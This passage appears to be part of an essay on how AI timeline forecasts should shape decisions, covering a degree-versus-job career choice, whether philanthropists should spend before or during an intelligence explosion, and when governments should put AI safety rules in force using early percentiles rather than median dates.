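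### A degree or a job

*Timelines to what?* finds the same sensitivity in a realistic career choice. Someone can start either a two-year master's degree in public policy or an entry-level policy job in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the job would give seven years of work, and the degree would give five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is also worth seven. With a probability distribution over arrival dates instead of a single date, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

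The post then turns to when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since some will come before it is transformative and others after. Greenblatt's rough estimate was 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. A student would miss the first 15% but be 40% more effective during the next 45%, a gain of 18%, so the degree is more clearly the better choice. But if work before 2029 has three times as much influence as work in the following eight years, the loss triples from 15 to 45 while the gain stays at 18, and the job is easily the better choice.

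The factor of three comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the post it could be totally wrong. But any factor above 1.2 favours the job, so the exact figure matters less than it seems. The 40% is just as important, because even with the factor of three, a degree that made someone twice as effective would be as good as the job. People differ at least that much in how well a course suits them, which supports the advice in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* to think more about personal fit than about the median.

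### A fund to spend now or later

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* explains that a funder who spends early can pay for more research in case AGI comes soon, while one who invests the money first can pay for more research in total. A dispute from August 2026 about this choice is mostly about things other than the date of AGI, even though the date seems like it should matter a lot.

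The philosopher Will MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion itself, rather than treat AGI as a deadline for spending it. He thinks investments could grow 10 to 100 times, and that AI workers could do much of the research during the explosion. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, he suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which distributes donors' money, thinks the share should be 30–50%.

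Manifund's best argument is that many future donors already own shares in AI companies, so if one donor's billion dollars grows tenfold, theirs will too. A billion that could have been half of this year's giving might then be ten billion in a year when others give a trillion. New organisations also need years to learn how to use large sums. Manifund has an interest in donors giving now, and suggested its own grants programme as a place for $100 million, but the argument about other donors doesn't depend on trusting Manifund. A more exact date for AGI wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what money will buy once the explosion starts.

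Some deadlines don't depend on AGI. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that political money was worth more in 2026 than it will be in 2028, because the events of 2026 will shape what candidates campaign on two years later.

### When being late costs more than being early

A government that wants a safety rule in force before AGI arrives shouldn't normally aim for the median date. Suppose each year the rule is early costs 1 point in unnecessary work for companies, and each year it is late does 3 points of harm. Delaying the rule by a year saves 1 point if AGI hasn't arrived and costs 3 if it has. The two balance when the chance that AGI has arrived is 25%, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. In general, the best date is the one by which

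chance that AGI has arrived = cost of a year early ÷ (cost of a year early + cost of a year late)

For Ines, whose median is 2035, the 25% date is the end of 2030. If being late were nine times as bad as being early, she should want the rule in force at her 10% date, the end of 2028. Passing a law and putting it into practice takes time, so work on it would have to start well before then.

This is why an early percentile can matter more than the median. In 2025, Greenblatt reported that his median date for fully automated AI research was about two years later than before. His 25th percentile had shifted by a similar amount, and he thought that shift was perhaps more important.

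Acting early can also do harm. A rule written too soon may regulate the wrong technology, and if being early does as much harm as being late, the formula gives the median after all. Because governments often have to act before they know enough, the technology scholar David Collingridge recommended measures that they can reverse. Adopting a rule too early does less harm if the rule is easy to change, which justifies an earlier date.

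Forecasters who disagree about the median may still give a government almost the same advice. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart, but their 10th percentiles were only five months apart. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, a rule that has to be in force before an Automated Coder arrives is due by the 10th percentile, which falls in the first half of 2027 in both forecasts.
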